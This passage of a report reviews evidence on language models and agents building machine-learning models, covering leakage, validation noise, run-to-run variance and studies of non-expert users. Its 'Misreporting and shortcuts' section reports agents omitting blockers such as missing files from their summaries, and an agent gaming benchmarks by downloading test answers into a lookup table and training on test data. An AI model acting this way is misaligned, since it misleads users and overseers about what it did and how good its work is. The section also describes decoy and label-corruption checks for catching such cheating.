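Luo and colleagues conclude that people working with AI do better than either alone. The contest supports the claim that they do better than AI alone, though that comparison is the uneven one above. It doesn't show that they do better than people alone, because every team was free to use AI and there was no group working without it.

The teams' accounts of what people contributed are more useful than the ranking. On some teams, a person worked out why a model was failing (for instance, because the test data differed from the training data) before asking the AI for a fix. Others added knowledge that was not in the data, such as the normal ranges of vital signs or the credit thresholds that banks apply. Several discarded elaborate features proposed by AI after finding that they lowered validation scores. Some chose a model with a slightly worse validation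 score because they suspected the better one was overfitting. One team began with autonomous agents but gave them up because they needed too much prompting and cost too much.

A nurse could supply the normal ranges without any training in machine learning. A language model probably knows them too, and may have needed only more time or a hint to use them. Suspecting a model because its validation score looks too good takes a different kind of knowledge, which the clinic manager doesn't have.

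### The competition that three language models helped to win

In March 2026, an entrant using three language models, GPT-5.4 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, won a Kaggle Playground competition to predict which customers would leave a telecom company. According to NVIDIA's *Winning a Kaggle Competition with Generative AI–Assisted Coding*, the language models wrote over 600,000 lines of code and ran 850 experiments. The winning entry combined 150 of the resulting models in a four-level stack.

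The entrant, who wrote the account for NVIDIA's developer blog, directed the work throughout, following a "Kaggle Grandmaster playbook" named after the site's highest rank. The language models explored the data, built simple models of several kinds, improved the features, and then combined the results. The entrant required every experiment, including the failures, to save its out-of-fold predictions, which made the final stack possible. Some ideas came from the entrant and others from the language models, which also searched research papers and forum posts.

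The models mainly contributed speed, since nobody could write code for 850 experiments by hand in that time. The person contributed the plan and the technical vocabulary. The sample prompts include requests for a "kfold XGBoost model", hill climbing and knowledge distillation, and someone who had never heard of these would not think to ask for them. This is the circular dependency that Yao and colleagues described. An agent such as Pro² Agent might now make the same plan unaided, but this win is evidence only of what an expert can do with language models.

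The result is also weak evidence of how useful the last few experiments were. OpenAI lists two earlier Playground competitions among those with almost no gap between the top and median scores. A telecom company might have done nearly as well with one ordinary model.

### Training other language models

Human developers still outperform agents on PostTrainBench, where agents further train small language models. The benchmark pairs four models with seven tests of different skills. In the results that Chen and colleagues reproduce, versions tuned by the models' own developers average 51.1, while those tuned by Claude Fable 5, the best agent, average 41.8.

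The gap varies widely between skills. Claude Fable 5 comes close to the developers on school mathematics (83.5 against 87.0) but gets less than half their score on competition mathematics (13.3 against 29.2). GPT-5.6 Sol beats the developers at calling software functions correctly (94.4 against 85.0). The developers presumably were not limited to the agents' ten hours, so the benchmark probably understates what agents can do with more resources.

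### What the clinic manager can hand over

If the clinic ran its own Kaggle competition, somebody would first have to define a missed visit, choose the metric, set aside a fair test set and remove the columns that staff fill in after the appointment. The evidence suggests that a current agent would then build a model as good as those of most human entrants, and often good enough for a medal. The manager could therefore delegate the modelling step with some confidence.

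If nobody removed the follow-up column, the agent would score even better, and the grader would award a gold medal to a model that is nearly useless in practice. A medal rate cannot distinguish these two cases, because it is measured with the task and data already fixed. Even a high medal rate is no evidence that an agent, or a manager working with one, would frame the clinic's problem correctly.

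## What do language models get wrong when they develop models?

Crashes are becoming rare, and the user at least notices them. Mistakes that produce no error message are still common. Bencsik, Velkey and Udvarnoki (2026), in *LLM Agent Performance on Obfuscated Financial Data*, gave four Claude models the same data and ten different prompts. In 39 of the 162 runs that reported a validation score, the score was far better than the resulting model later achieved, and in 26 of those 39 Claude had made the same mistake in splitting the data.

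### Failures that stop the program

*ML2B* (2025), a benchmark of generated pipelines, lists typical causes of crashes. The models put set-up code where other programs could not reach it, or called library functions that newer versions had removed, and did not adapt even when the error message identified the problem.

Stronger models produce fewer invalid submissions. *MARS* (2026) ran AIRA-dojo, a Meta agent that searches over programs much as AIDE does, on MLE-bench's hardest competitions. The agent made a valid submission in 82.2% of runs with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 97.8% with Gemini 3 Pro. In the financial experiment, 15 of the 16 invalid runs came from Haiku 4.5, the weakest of the four models. It labelled its predictions with row numbers instead of the required identifiers, a mistake that a simple format check catches.

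Some failures stop the program late or not at all. *When the Code Autopilot Breaks* (2025), a study of machine learning for small devices, describes scripts that processed a dataset, never saved the result, and still printed a success message with the path of a file that did not exist. The next step then crashed. If the folder had contained an older file with the same name, the next step would have read it, and probably nobody would have noticed. Checking that the file exists and has a current date, rather than relying on the message, would catch both problems.

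### A column from the future

Staff fill in the clinic's follow-up column only after a missed visit. *LeakBench* (Bao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents mistakenly use columns of this kind. The task was to predict, usually at admission, whether a patient would die in hospital. The records also included facts that staff add later, such as length of stay, procedures performed and complications that developed on the ward.

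GPT-6 Astra and DeepSeek Flash each used at least one of these late columns in all ten of their runs. When told that the prediction happens at admission, neither used any of them in any run. On the benchmark's synthetic data, a model's AUPRC was 0.45 with the late columns and 0.27 without them. ROC AUC, the more common metric, differed much less, so a leaderboard based on it could hide the leak.

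The result depends on the model. Fable 5.1, which the researchers tested in a chat window, avoided the late columns even without the instruction. In August 2026, an older DeepSeek model broke the instruction in nine of ten runs, and GPT-4o did so in four of ten, although the researchers don't have full logs of those runs. A sentence about timing is easy to add and works well with current models, but it doesn't guarantee that a model will avoid the late columns.

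It probably works because the model has learned that nobody can tell the length of a stay on the first day. The model would presumably apply the same reasoning to a column called "follow-up call" if the manager wrote that she needs the prediction two days before the visit. It couldn't do this with a column called "status 2", because the name doesn't describe what the column contains.

Bao and colleagues also built a stricter check that does not depend on the language model's judgement. It gives every column j a label:

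$$A_j = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if staff record } j \text{ by the prediction time} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A column built from others takes the lowest label among its sources, and the check rejects any column whose sources the agent has not declared. This closes a loophole that one agent had used when it combined length of stay and procedures into an undocumented "risk score". A filter that looked only at column names failed. In the August tests, agents that had to revise their work until it passed the check used no late columns in any run.

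Somebody still has to write the labels, and independent clinicians have not yet reviewed the ones in LeakBench. The clinic manager could write hers in an hour if she had a reason to. She would go down the list of columns and note when staff fill in each one, which requires no statistics.

The same error can come from the timing of the data. Jin and colleagues describe an agent that forecast the electricity use and production of Estonian customers with solar panels. It gave its model rolling averages that ended two hours before each forecast, but the real figures arrive two days late. The average error was 29.24 on its own validation data but 234.15 on the hidden test data, because the averages were missing there and the program filled the gaps with zeros. Another run had access to lessons from related competitions, such as forecasting retail sales, but none on forecasting energy. The lessons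 included advice to test a model under the delays it will face in use. This run's validation error was slightly higher, at 31.91, but its test error was 57.12, so choosing between the two by validation error would have meant picking the worse model.

### The same patient on both sides of the split

An agent's split, like AutoGluon's random folds, can put some of a patient's appointments in the training data and others in the validation data. If few other patients are 71, live 6.4 kilometres away and see the same doctor, a flexible model can learn from nine missed visits to predict another whenever it sees that combination.

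*Model validation in machine learning* (2026) says that a sharp drop in score when each patient's rows are kept in one fold is a warning sign, and recommends splitting that way from the start. Whether that is the right remedy depends on whom the model will serve. Recognising a returning patient is fair because the clinic does know that patient's past, but it doesn't help with new patients. Random folds also let the model learn from a visit in March to predict one in January, which never happens in use. The clinic should therefore hold out the latest months and score the model separately on new patients.

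The financial experiment measured how often agents get this wrong. Each row described one futures contract (an agreement to trade something later at a set price) on one day, and the model had to rank the contracts by their returns over 20 trading days. For the same contract, the return periods of two neighbouring days share 19 of those 20 days, so the two rows are nearly identical. An agent that holds out random days for validation therefore leaves a near-copy of almost every validation row in the training data.

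Bencsik and colleagues found that 28 runs validated on randomly chosen days, and 26 of them overstated their score by more than 0.2. The score was a rank correlation, where 1 is a perfect ordering and 0 means the predicted order is unrelated to the real one, and real scores were mostly around 0.1. The 115 runs that validated on later days nearly all reported accurate scores, with a median error of 0.009 below the real score. On the seven prompts that asked for ordinary modelling without specifying how to validate, Sonnet 5.5 chose random days in 18 of 35 runs, Opus 5.5 in 5 and Fable 5.1 in none. Several Opus and Fable agents noticed the overlap between training and validation data and chose a different split.

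When the prompt prescribed the split, no run overstated its score by more than 0.049, so an instruction fixes this leak too. This instruction is harder to give, though, because the manager can easily say when she needs the prediction but is unlikely to ask for grouped cross-validation with a gap.

Scanning the code does not catch all leakage. *ML2B* ran a static analysis, which reads a program without executing it, on 2,520 generated pipelines. It flagged fewer than 10% for possible leakage, and 4% remained after the researchers removed false alarms. The rate is low partly because the method only detects faults in the code, such as training on the rows that the model must predict. It misses the leakage from a random split of daily data because the code is standard and doesn't show that the rows overlap.

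Leaks also differ in how much harm they do. *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal* (2026) compared each leaky pipeline with a clean one on the same split. Duplicate rows on both sides of the split inflated the scores of random forests most, while using the test data to choose columns did more harm to simpler methods such as logistic regression. Preparation steps that ignore the outcome, such as filling gaps with a median taken from all the data, may have small effects in either direction. A checker with limited time should therefore look for repeated patients before checking how gaps were filled.

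*A Grammar of Machine Learning Workflows* (2026) proposes a modelling library that blocks leaky sequences of steps, whether a person or a language model wrote them. It notes that earlier researchers had found leakage in 648 published papers across 30 fields, so language models have learned from much flawed human code. It also claims that a language model asked for a classifier will evaluate it on the test set, but the 4% above suggests this is too sweeping. The library works well against the leaks it covers, but it cannot detect leaks that depend on when someone, such as a receptionist, fills in a column.

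### Picking the luckiest of many candidates

An agent that writes a hundred programs and keeps the best one has a problem even if none of them leaks. Take a task with 500 validation rows and 100 programs, each of which is truly right in 80% of cases. Luck makes their measured scores differ, with a standard error of

$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{500}} \approx 0.018$$

or 1.8 percentage points. If the errors of the programs are independent, the highest of 100 such scores lies on average about 2.5 standard errors above the true value. The winner will therefore show about 84.5% and still be right only 80% of the time on new cases.

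In practice the errors are not independent, because programs that score the same rows tend to fail on the same difficult ones. If ρ is the correlation between the errors of any two programs, the expected best score is roughly

$$0.80 + z_n\,\sigma\sqrt{1-\rho}$$

where z_n is the average maximum of n draws from a standard bell curve. A correlation of 0.9 means that two programs differ in whether they are right on only about 16 of the 500 rows.

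| Programs tried | Independent errors | ρ = 0.75 | ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 82.8% | 81.4% | 80.9% |
| 100 | 84.5% | 82.2% | 81.4% |
| 1,000 | 85.8% | 82.9% | 81.8% |

Because all the programs so far are equally good, the only harm is an inflated score. If we add a program with a true accuracy of 82%, it gets the top score only about 9% of the time when errors are independent, because another program usually beats it by luck. With a correlation of 0.9, it gets the top score about 84% of the time. Errors become nearly independent when each program draws its own validation rows, which AIDE allows.

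The clinic is in a worse position than the one in this example because one validation fold holds about 96 missed visits, so a measured recall of 50% has a standard error of about 5 points.

Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025), in *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning*, ran AIRA-dojo agents for 24 hours on the 22 easier MLE-bench competitions. AIDE's validation scores kept rising while its results on the test data levelled off and then dipped slightly. If the agents had submitted whichever of their programs scored best on the test data, their medal rate would have been 9 to 13 points higher. That is an upper limit on the gain from better selection, because choosing by test score also benefits from luck on the test rows. The paper calls this pattern systematic overfitting, meaning that the search had adapted to quirks of the validation data.

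Many of the same researchers later changed their minds. Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026), in *AIRA2*, argue that the cause was mostly noise in the scoring. In their new system, the agents train on 80% of the labelled data. A separate program scores every candidate on the same fixed 10%, whose answers the agents never see, and a further 10% serves only for the final choice. On 30 MLE-bench competitions, this is how the agents' average position on the human leaderboard developed:

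| Scoring | 3 hours | 24 hours | 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents score their own programs | 43rd percentile | 57th | 56th |
| Fixed, hidden scoring | 60th | 72nd | 76th |

In the text, Hambardzumyan and colleagues put the gain slightly lower, at 13.0 points after 24 hours and 18.4 after 72. They argue for noise because choosing the final program on the 10% of rows that had guided the search worked almost as well as choosing it on the untouched 10%. If the agents had been adapting to the search rows, choosing on those rows should have worked noticeably worse. They add that real overfitting may still appear as agents get more computing time.

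The experiment gives convincing evidence that the new scoring helps, but weaker evidence of why, because the new scoring changed several things at once. It removed both lucky splits and bugs in the agents' own scoring code. In a competition to predict which of two chatbot answers a user preferred, for example, one program stored the outcomes as words but set the scoring function to look for the numbers 0, 1 and 2. The function found no matches and returned an error of 0.0, a perfect score, whatever the model predicted. A search that selects programs by this score keeps that program as its best until the end.

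Either way, the clinic should use one fixed set of validation rows for every comparison, score models with a program that the agent cannot edit, and leave the latest 1,000 appointments untouched until a single final test.

Even testing on a held-out period can mislead if that period is unusual. In the financial experiment, 96% of the valid runs scored below zero on the period right after the training data, yet 98% scored above zero in all four later periods. A modeller who relied on the first period would have rejected nearly every good model.

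### Different results from the same request

A person who asks an agent for a model usually asks once, so the spread between runs matters as much as the average. *TML-bench* (Pinchuk, 2026) tested ten open-weight language models on four Kaggle competitions with time limits of 4, 10 and 20 minutes, and collected five successful runs for every combination of language model, competition and time limit. On the easiest task, predicting the risk of road accidents, many of the language models scored about the same. On other tasks, some language models' scores varied a lot from run to run.

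| Task and time limit | Model | Median error | Middle half of the runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shop foot traffic, 20 minutes | GLM 4.7 Flash | 0.108 | 0.070 to 0.222 |
| Shop foot traffic, 10 minutes | DeepSeek V3.1 Terminus | 0.069 | 0.067 to 0.166 |
| Exam scores, 4 minutes | Nemotron 3 Nano | 9.05 | 9.04 to 10.60 |
| Exam scores, 10 minutes | TNG-R1T2-Chimera | 10.20 | 9.09 to 13.44 |

The best model's median error on foot traffic was about 0.066 at both of those time limits. DeepSeek's typical run was nearly as good, but at least one of its five runs had more than twice its typical error. More time did not reliably help. In 17 of the 40 combinations of model and competition, the median got worse at least once as the time limit increased, though the 20-minute runs also had different instructions.

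Success rates also varied between models, including the strong ones, but Pinchuk shows them only in charts. The median scores cover only successful runs, so they leave out the failed attempts a user would have to wait through. The ranking includes only models with at least five successful runs in every setting. The models are from 2025, and some are small.

Newer models still vary from run to run. On seven of the ten prompts in the financial experiment, the choice of language model explained less than half of the variation between runs. The largest spreads came from a few runs that performed far worse than the rest. This suggests that running the agent several times and averaging the predictions would be an easy remedy. Bencsik and colleagues found that the average of a model's runs beat its median run in 37 of 39 cases. The clinic manager could do this herself without understanding any of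 the programs, though it would cost several times as much.

### Familiar choices

Agents tend to use the same few methods. Küken, Purucker and Hutter reported in *Large Language Models Engineer Too Many Simple Features for Tabular Data* (2024) that language models favoured simple operations, such as adding two columns, and often neglected more complex ones, such as grouping rows and then summarising each group. The clinic's most promising new column, the number of visits each patient has missed before, requires grouping and summarising.

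Two years later, agents showed the same habit in their choice of models and data. Five prompts in the financial experiment left the type of model open, and 99 of the 100 runs on those prompts built boosted decision trees, alone or in an ensemble. Most runs that described their inputs kept all 178 columns. When the prompt first allowed agents to learn from 14 related outcomes as well, only 1 run in 20 did.

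Uniform choices are not necessarily a mistake. Boosted trees are a sensible default for tables, and the runs with the most freedom included the best ones. But freedom mainly helped the stronger models. Fable's median score rose from 0.109 on the most restrictive prompt to 0.134 on the three loosest, and Opus's rose from 0.108 to 0.124, while Sonnet's and Haiku's hardly changed. Uniformity becomes a problem when someone asks three agents for a second opinion and gets the same model, with the same weaknesses, from each.

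A user who knows the subject can counter the habit by telling the agent what might matter.

### The wrong metric or the wrong question

Agents optimise whatever number they have, and a good number can still lead to a bad decision. Bao and colleagues include a test for this, called net benefit, which counts the useful alarms and subtracts the false ones at a price. For every 100 appointments, it can be written as

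$$\text{net benefit} = TP - \frac{FP}{k}$$

Here TP is the number of patients the clinic phones who would have missed their visit, FP is the number it phones who would have come anyway, and k is how many unnecessary calls the clinic would accept to save one visit. Suppose each of the TP calls saves a visit. Of 100 patients, 12 would miss their visit. A model flags 20 patients, including 6 of those 12.

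| Wasted calls worth one saved visit (k) | Phone everyone | Phone the 20 flagged | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 7.4 | 5.3 | Phone everyone |
| 9 | 2.2 | 4.4 | Use the model |
| 4 | −10.0 | 2.5 | Use the model |
| 2 | −32.0 | −1.0 | Phone nobody |

Every row has the same model and the same AUPRC. If a call costs the clinic almost nothing because software sends the reminders, the manager doesn't need a model. An agent that goes straight to building one has answered the wrong question. It would first need to ask what a call costs, which the receptionist knows.

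One of the test cases that Bao and colleagues constructed fails this way. It uses no late columns and ranks patients well (ROC AUC 0.76), but it raises so many alarms that at low thresholds it does no better than treating everyone, and at a 10% threshold it does net harm.

A vague request can also lead an agent to choose the wrong inputs. In Haiku's worst valid run in the financial experiment, the program used the other outcomes as input columns. Those columns are blank for new data, and the model scored 0.017.

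### Misreporting and shortcuts

The agents in the financial experiment honestly reported the scores they had measured, but the scores were inflated because the measurement was bad. The researchers had also left a file of fake answers on the machine as a decoy, where an agent searching for the real ones would find it. No run's predictions matched the fake answers better than chance, so apparently no agent used them.

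Other agents leave out problems they ran into. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that in two tests the new models failed more often than their predecessor to mention something that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex cut these omissions substantially. A clinic's agent could build a model without last year's appointments because the file would not open, and not mention this in its summary. To help catch this, the manager could ask the agent to list every file it used and how many rows it read, and compare the row counts with her own.

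Agents also game the tests used to evaluate them. Hambardzumyan and colleagues ran their system on 20 tasks from recent research, and it beat the best published result on 11. They then checked the code by hand and found that 5 of the 11 wins relied on shortcuts or unfair advantages. On a set of questions about financial reports, the agent downloaded the original dataset, extracted the test answers and built a lookup table from them, scoring 1.0 compared with 0.78 for the best published method. On a language-understanding task, it trained on data that included the test cases. In the milder cases, it chose an existing model that had probably been trained on the test problems or had been trained on something very similar.

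Hidden scoring did not prevent this, because the answers were on the public internet. An agent working on the clinic's data could not download the answers, since they are not published. The closest equivalent is the follow-up column in the clinic's own spreadsheet.

*The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) describes a test that detects a program's use of the test labels without anyone reading its code. The tester corrupts a known share of the labels at random. If 10% of them are wrong, a model built without access to them can't score clearly above 90%, so a higher score means that the program used the labels.

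### Which of these failures does AutoML share?

AutoML runs the same tested code every time, which rules out several of these failures.

| Failure | What the user sees | AutoML's fixed procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Crash or unusable output | An error | Mostly prevents it |
| Column that staff fill in too late | A good score | Shares it |
| Same patient on both sides of the split | A good score | Shares it, unless the user sets up the folds |
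| Bug in the scoring code | A perfect score | Prevents it, since developers have tested the metrics |
| Luckiest of many candidates | A somewhat high score | Reduces it, since candidates face the same folds |
| Uneven results between runs | One result, good or bad | Mostly prevents it |
| Familiar choices | A decent score | Shares it, since the list of models is fixed |
| Wrong metric or question | A good score | Shares it |
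| Omissions in the report | A reassuring summary | Prevents it, since it writes no summary of its own |

An agent that uses an AutoML library for the modelling gets most of these protections, but it still writes the code that prepares the data.

There is direct evidence that AutoML also makes the late-column mistake. Bao and colleagues ran a simple optimiser, with no language model, that repeatedly added whichever column raised the validation score most. It chose the late columns too, and switching its target from ROC AUC to AUPRC changed nothing. It picked the same leaks in all ten runs. The optimiser cannot read a sentence such as "we predict at admission", so someone has to find the late columns and delete them by hand. GPT-6 Astra avoided them when given that sentence.

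## Can people without machine learning training build good models with a language model?

People without machine learning training can often use a language model to build a model that runs, if someone else has defined the question and prepared the data. No study yet shows them building a good model from raw records. In studies that compare beginners with people who already program, the programmers usually get better results from the same tool.

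### The trial at Boston Consulting Group

*GenAI as an Exoskeleton*, by Wiles, Krayer and colleagues, reports the largest test, a randomised trial at Boston Consulting Group (BCG) in March and April 2024. More than 60% of the consultants had never written code or knew only the basics. Half had access to ChatGPT with GPT-4 and took a 15-to-20-minute lesson in prompting it for technical problems. The other half took a lesson of the same length on using Google and programming question-and-answer sites. Of the 986 consultants who signed up, 487 finished, and the analysis covers only those. As a benchmark, 44 BCG data scientists did the tasks without AI. Several of the researchers worked for BCG and one for OpenAI, so both companies had an interest in the outcome, but the team registered the study's design in advance.

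Each consultant drew two of three tasks at random and had 90 minutes for each. In the coding task, they cleaned and merged two files of customers and orders in Python and found the five customers with the highest average cost. In the statistics task, they looked for mistakes in a plan for predicting which couples would take out a mortgage, and interpreted plots of a model's errors. In the prediction task, they used past international football results to judge how predictable each match was.

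The researchers designed the tasks so that ChatGPT could help with all of them, but a consultant who just copied its answer would be wrong. The trial therefore measures what people can do with GPT-4 on problems slightly too hard for GPT-4 alone. The table shows average scores in points relative to the data scientists' average, which is set to 0.

| Task | Without ChatGPT | With ChatGPT | Gain | Gain for people who had never coded |
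|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | −63 | −14 | 49 | 55 |
| Statistics | −32 | −12 | 20 | 31 |
| Prediction | −43 | −26 | 18 | 9, which may be chance |

(The prediction gain comes out at 17 or 18 points, depending on the analysis.)

On the coding task, the consultants with ChatGPT were statistically close to the data scientists, but few of them got the right answer. Of the 167 who handed in the task, five named the right five customers, and nobody without ChatGPT did. The researchers therefore scored the share of ten steps each person got right, so a consultant could come within 14 points of the benchmark and still deliver the wrong list.

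The instructions also told everyone how to treat missing, junk and duplicate entries, because the researchers wanted to test coding separately from knowing what to clean. The clinic manager would have no such instructions and would have to notice for herself that her staff record a missed visit in three different ways. BCG's own account, *GenAI Doesn't Just Increase Productivity. It Expands Capabilities* (Sack, Krayer and colleagues, 2024), adds that the consultants often cleaned data with no-code tools, so they knew what a correct result should look like.

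### How the prediction score works

The prediction task is the closest to the clinic's problem. The consultants had a table of matches with the date, the teams, the tournament and the goals. They gave each match a number for its predictability, by any method they liked, and named the most surprising result. There is no answer key for such a question, so the researchers compared each consultant's numbers with those of the data scientists:

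$$\text{score} = -\min_{d}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|p_i - q_{d,i}\right|$$

Here p_i is the consultant's number for match i, q_{d,i} is data scientist d's number for the same match, and n is the number of matches. All numbers are first put on a common scale. Suppose a consultant answers 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2 for three matches. One data scientist answered 0.8, 0.6 and 0.1, an average difference of 0.1. Another answered 0.3, 0.9 and 0.7, an average difference of 0.5. The formula uses the closest data scientist, so the consultant scores −0.1.

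This score measures how closely an answer resembles a professional's. Nobody tested the models on later matches, and a consultant who found a better method than all 44 data scientists would have lost points for it. The gap between the consultants and the data scientists is also hard to interpret, because each data scientist matches their own answer and so scores 0. Another data scientist working independently would probably have scored below 0.

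Even so, the consultants with ChatGPT did not do very well. They averaged −0.26, which is closer to a random score than to 0. Someone who filled in the table at random would score about −0.33, though this is a rough estimate that assumes the data scientists' numbers were spread evenly between 0 and 1.

People who had never coded gained about 9 points from ChatGPT on this task, with a margin of error that includes zero, while competent coders gained 27. The groups were small, so the difference between them could be due to chance. On the other two tasks, however, people who had never coded gained at least as much as the coders.

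Sack and colleagues say that ChatGPT tended to misunderstand the goal when a consultant pasted in the whole task without breaking it down. They say consultants with ChatGPT were more likely to be led astray on this task than those without it, but also 15 percentage points more likely to choose machine learning and apply it properly. Both can be true if ChatGPT gave some people a better method and led others to solve the wrong problem. They suggest that coders do better because programming teaches people to split a problem into parts they can check, but the trial did not test that explanation.

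### What the consultants learned

After the tasks, all participants answered five technical questions without ChatGPT, such as how to filter rows in Python or the chance of three heads in three coin tosses. The group that had worked with ChatGPT did no better than the other group. Having done a task on the same subject did not reliably help either. Wiles and colleagues compare ChatGPT to an exoskeleton, a frame that makes people stronger only while they wear it.

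The test gave the consultants little chance to learn, because they had only 90 minutes per task and did not know that questions would follow. But *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) found something similar among people with far more experience. It compared coding agents with chatbots among 59 computer science students, who had programmed for more than five years on average. The students who used agents were productive but understood their code less well, which made it harder for them to extend. The clinic manager might not need to understand her model's code in the first month, but she would need to when the booking system changes and the model has to change with it, unless an agent can reliably make that change.

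Consultants who used ChatGPT for a few hours also became slightly worse at judging what it could do. Consultants with and without ChatGPT rated the chance that GPT-4 would solve each of seven problems, four of which it could not solve, such as finding the best move in a game of tic-tac-toe. The group without ChatGPT already overestimated GPT-4, giving those four problems an average chance of 65% to 75%, and the ChatGPT group's ratings were 5 to 10 points higher.

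### A chat window against a notebook

Yao and colleagues tested a remedy for the circular dependency they described in tools that expect users to know the vocabulary. They added a chat interface to AutoM3L's five modules and asked 15 people to build an image classifier and a text classifier. Each person did both tasks twice, once by chat and once in a programming notebook with AutoGluon installed.

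With the chat interface, 14 of the 15 participants finished the image task and all 15 finished the text task. With the notebook, 11 finished the image task and 10 finished the text task. Successful attempts took about half as long by chat (8.5 versus 17.3 minutes for images, and 7.2 versus 15.8 for text). Yao and colleagues conclude that the interface bridges the gap in expertise, but this claim goes well beyond their evidence.

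Few of the participants were non-experts. Eleven knew Python, four were AI engineers and one was a data scientist, which leaves four Python beginners. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that this may overstate the benefit for people without technical skills. They report larger gains among less experienced participants, and describe a business analyst who failed after 18 minutes in the notebook but succeeded in six minutes by chat. Larger gains for less experienced people are plausible, but with so few beginners the evidence is close to anecdotal.

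The tasks were undemanding for the system. For text, it used a small language model that its developers had already trained further on a public collection of film-review sentences, and the test sentences came from the same collection. The participants did not have to train the model themselves, and the test may have included sentences from its training data. The default image model was ResNet-50, whose standard version was trained on ImageNet, and the test images also came from ImageNet. There is no ready-made model of this kind for a clinic's attendance records.

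The paper is also unclear about what it compared the chat interface with. It describes the other condition as AutoGluon in a notebook, but in its table of definitions, AutoGluon stands for conventional AutoML with a graphical interface and notebooks stand for hand-written code. The mistakes it lists include mismatched tensor dimensions, badly configured data loaders and manual searches for hyperparameters. These are typical of writing a neural network by hand, which AutoGluon's three lines of code are meant to make unnecessary. If the participants wrote the networks themselves, the study compares a chat interface with programming and provides little evidence about AutoML.

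Several of the paper's numbers are also inconsistent. The paper gives 93.34% both as the share of participants who did better by chat and as the average accuracy of their models. According to the text, the chat interface eliminated syntax errors, but a table lists 2.1 per session. The study also gives no good estimate of how much more often beginners finish when they can type a request in English, though it is plausible that they do.

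### ChatGPT and four published clinical models

Tayebi Arasteh, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models streamline automated machine learning for clinical studies*, tested whether ChatGPT could match models that specialists had built. They gave ChatGPT the background and training data from four published medical studies with public data. For each study, they asked it to build the best model and give a probability for every patient in the test set, whose outcomes it did not see. When ChatGPT asked how to improve its accuracy, they declined to help. Each dataset took less than five minutes.

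The published studies did not include predictions for individual patients, so a data scientist with five years of experience rebuilt each study's best model to allow a direct comparison. The table shows each model's ROC AUC.

| Prediction | Published model | Data scientist's rebuilt model | ChatGPT's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of a rare hormone-producing tumour | 0.942 | 0.951 | 0.949 |
| Oesophageal cancer | 0.960 | 0.978 | 0.979 |
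| Hereditary hearing loss | 0.751 | 0.762 | 0.773 |
| Cardiac amyloidosis, a heart disease | 0.930 | 0.952 | 0.954 |

None of the differences between ChatGPT and the rebuilt models was statistically significant on this or four other metrics. In 2023, GPT-4 could therefore do the modelling step on a prepared medical table about as well as a data scientist. Two of the four studies appeared in 2021 and may have been in GPT-4's training data.

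The comparison doesn't show that ChatGPT's cancer model missed more than half of the cases. The model was right for 98.5% of the 6,698 people in the test set, but accuracy is as misleading here as at the clinic. Only 2% of them had the disease, so a model that flagged nobody would score about 98%. ChatGPT's model found 45.7% of the cases, while the published model found 94.5% but raised many more false alarms. ROC AUC doesn't reflect this difference because it ignores the cut-off above which a model raises an alarm. ChatGPT's model ranked people well enough to find many more cases with a lower cut-off. The data scientist's rebuilt model had the same problem and found 49.7%, so ChatGPT did about as well as the expert here.

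The study includes no untrained users, even though it concludes that ChatGPT puts machine learning within the reach of clinicians. The researchers typed the prompts, read the code, calculated the scores and checked the statistics step by step. The original authors had already collected the data, chosen the outcome and, in three of the four studies, set the test patients aside. The researchers acknowledge that everyday clinical data are messier and that ChatGPT's ability to handle them is untested.

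Studies of machine learning tools for non-experts often don't test them with non-experts. *Comparing manual vs. automated machine learning and deep learning models* ran code from OpenAI's o3 model without changes to predict which elderly patients would die within a year of a hip fracture. The approach is meant for doctors without machine learning knowledge, but the researchers wrote a detailed prompt to reproduce their own method and chose which AutoML tool the code should use, so the prompt contained their expertise. In *A human-centered automated machine learning agent with large language models*, Huang and Tao (2025) present an agent for non-experts but evaluate it on ten datasets without any users.

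### Experience matters more when there is time to use it

*Not Everyone Wins with LLMs* (Ma, Koedinger and Wu, 2025) gives a better view of how beginners and experienced people use the same tool. It followed 36 graduate students, from business to computer science, through a course on data science for product managers. They worked in an online notebook with Google's Gemini model built in. Over one term, they cleaned a table of 1,360 video games containing errors planted by the researchers, explored the data, built a simple model and presented the results. Graders assessed five modeling steps, from splitting the data to choosing the best candidate.

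In a classroom exercise with about 15 minutes per task, the researchers saw little sign of a gap between students with and without technical experience. In the homework, where students had about two weeks per assignment, technical experience predicted success, while familiarity with AI and self-rated communication skills were not enough. The difference may come from how students used Gemini. The computer logs show that experienced students gave clearer instructions and asked for ways to improve their plans, such as better charts, while beginners mostly used it to get past the latest error message. If so, the tool largely determines how far people get when time is short, and extra time helps those who know what to ask for next.

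A short demonstration in class improved the students' prompts but not their ability to evaluate the output, which the researchers think needs guided practice. The clinic manager could learn to write better prompts from a video, but the skill she lacks is evaluating the output.

In *Understanding the Effects of GenAI as No-Code Alternative for Teaching Machine Learning* (Strobel, 2026), students chose between generative AI and KNIME, a no-code program for building workflows. Generative AI was faster and more flexible, but harder to set up, and it required some familiarity with code. KNIME was more predictable and guided students through the steps. Strobel concludes that generative AI can complement no-code tools but not yet replace them.

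### Two experiments with agents from 2026

Very few studies have had people without machine learning training use the agents that now build most pipelines. Two studies from 2026 come close, with 35 participants in total.

Chen, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *MUSE*, gave 15 people from fields such as finance, architecture and botany two prediction tasks each, with 30 minutes per task. The tasks came from Kaggle and included forecasting product sales and predicting which telephone customers would leave. Participants wrote their own prompts to a data science agent, which ran on Claude Opus 4.6 for one task and the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 for the other. A pipeline counted as a success if it ran and the experimenters found no mistakes in its data preparation, choice of model, training or evaluation.

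Some participants saw only the agent's raw log of code and messages. Others used DiLLS, an interface that summarised the log in layers and warned of suspicious steps. The rest used MUSE, the researchers' own system, which also let them question a step, check a result or choose a repair from a list. The success rate was 50% with raw logs and 90% with either DiLLS or MUSE.

Chen and colleagues conclude that expertise made no significant difference, but they compared only how long people took and how often they started over. Their results for each participant show a clear split in who succeeded.

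| Interface | Tasks completed by experts | Tasks completed by non-experts |
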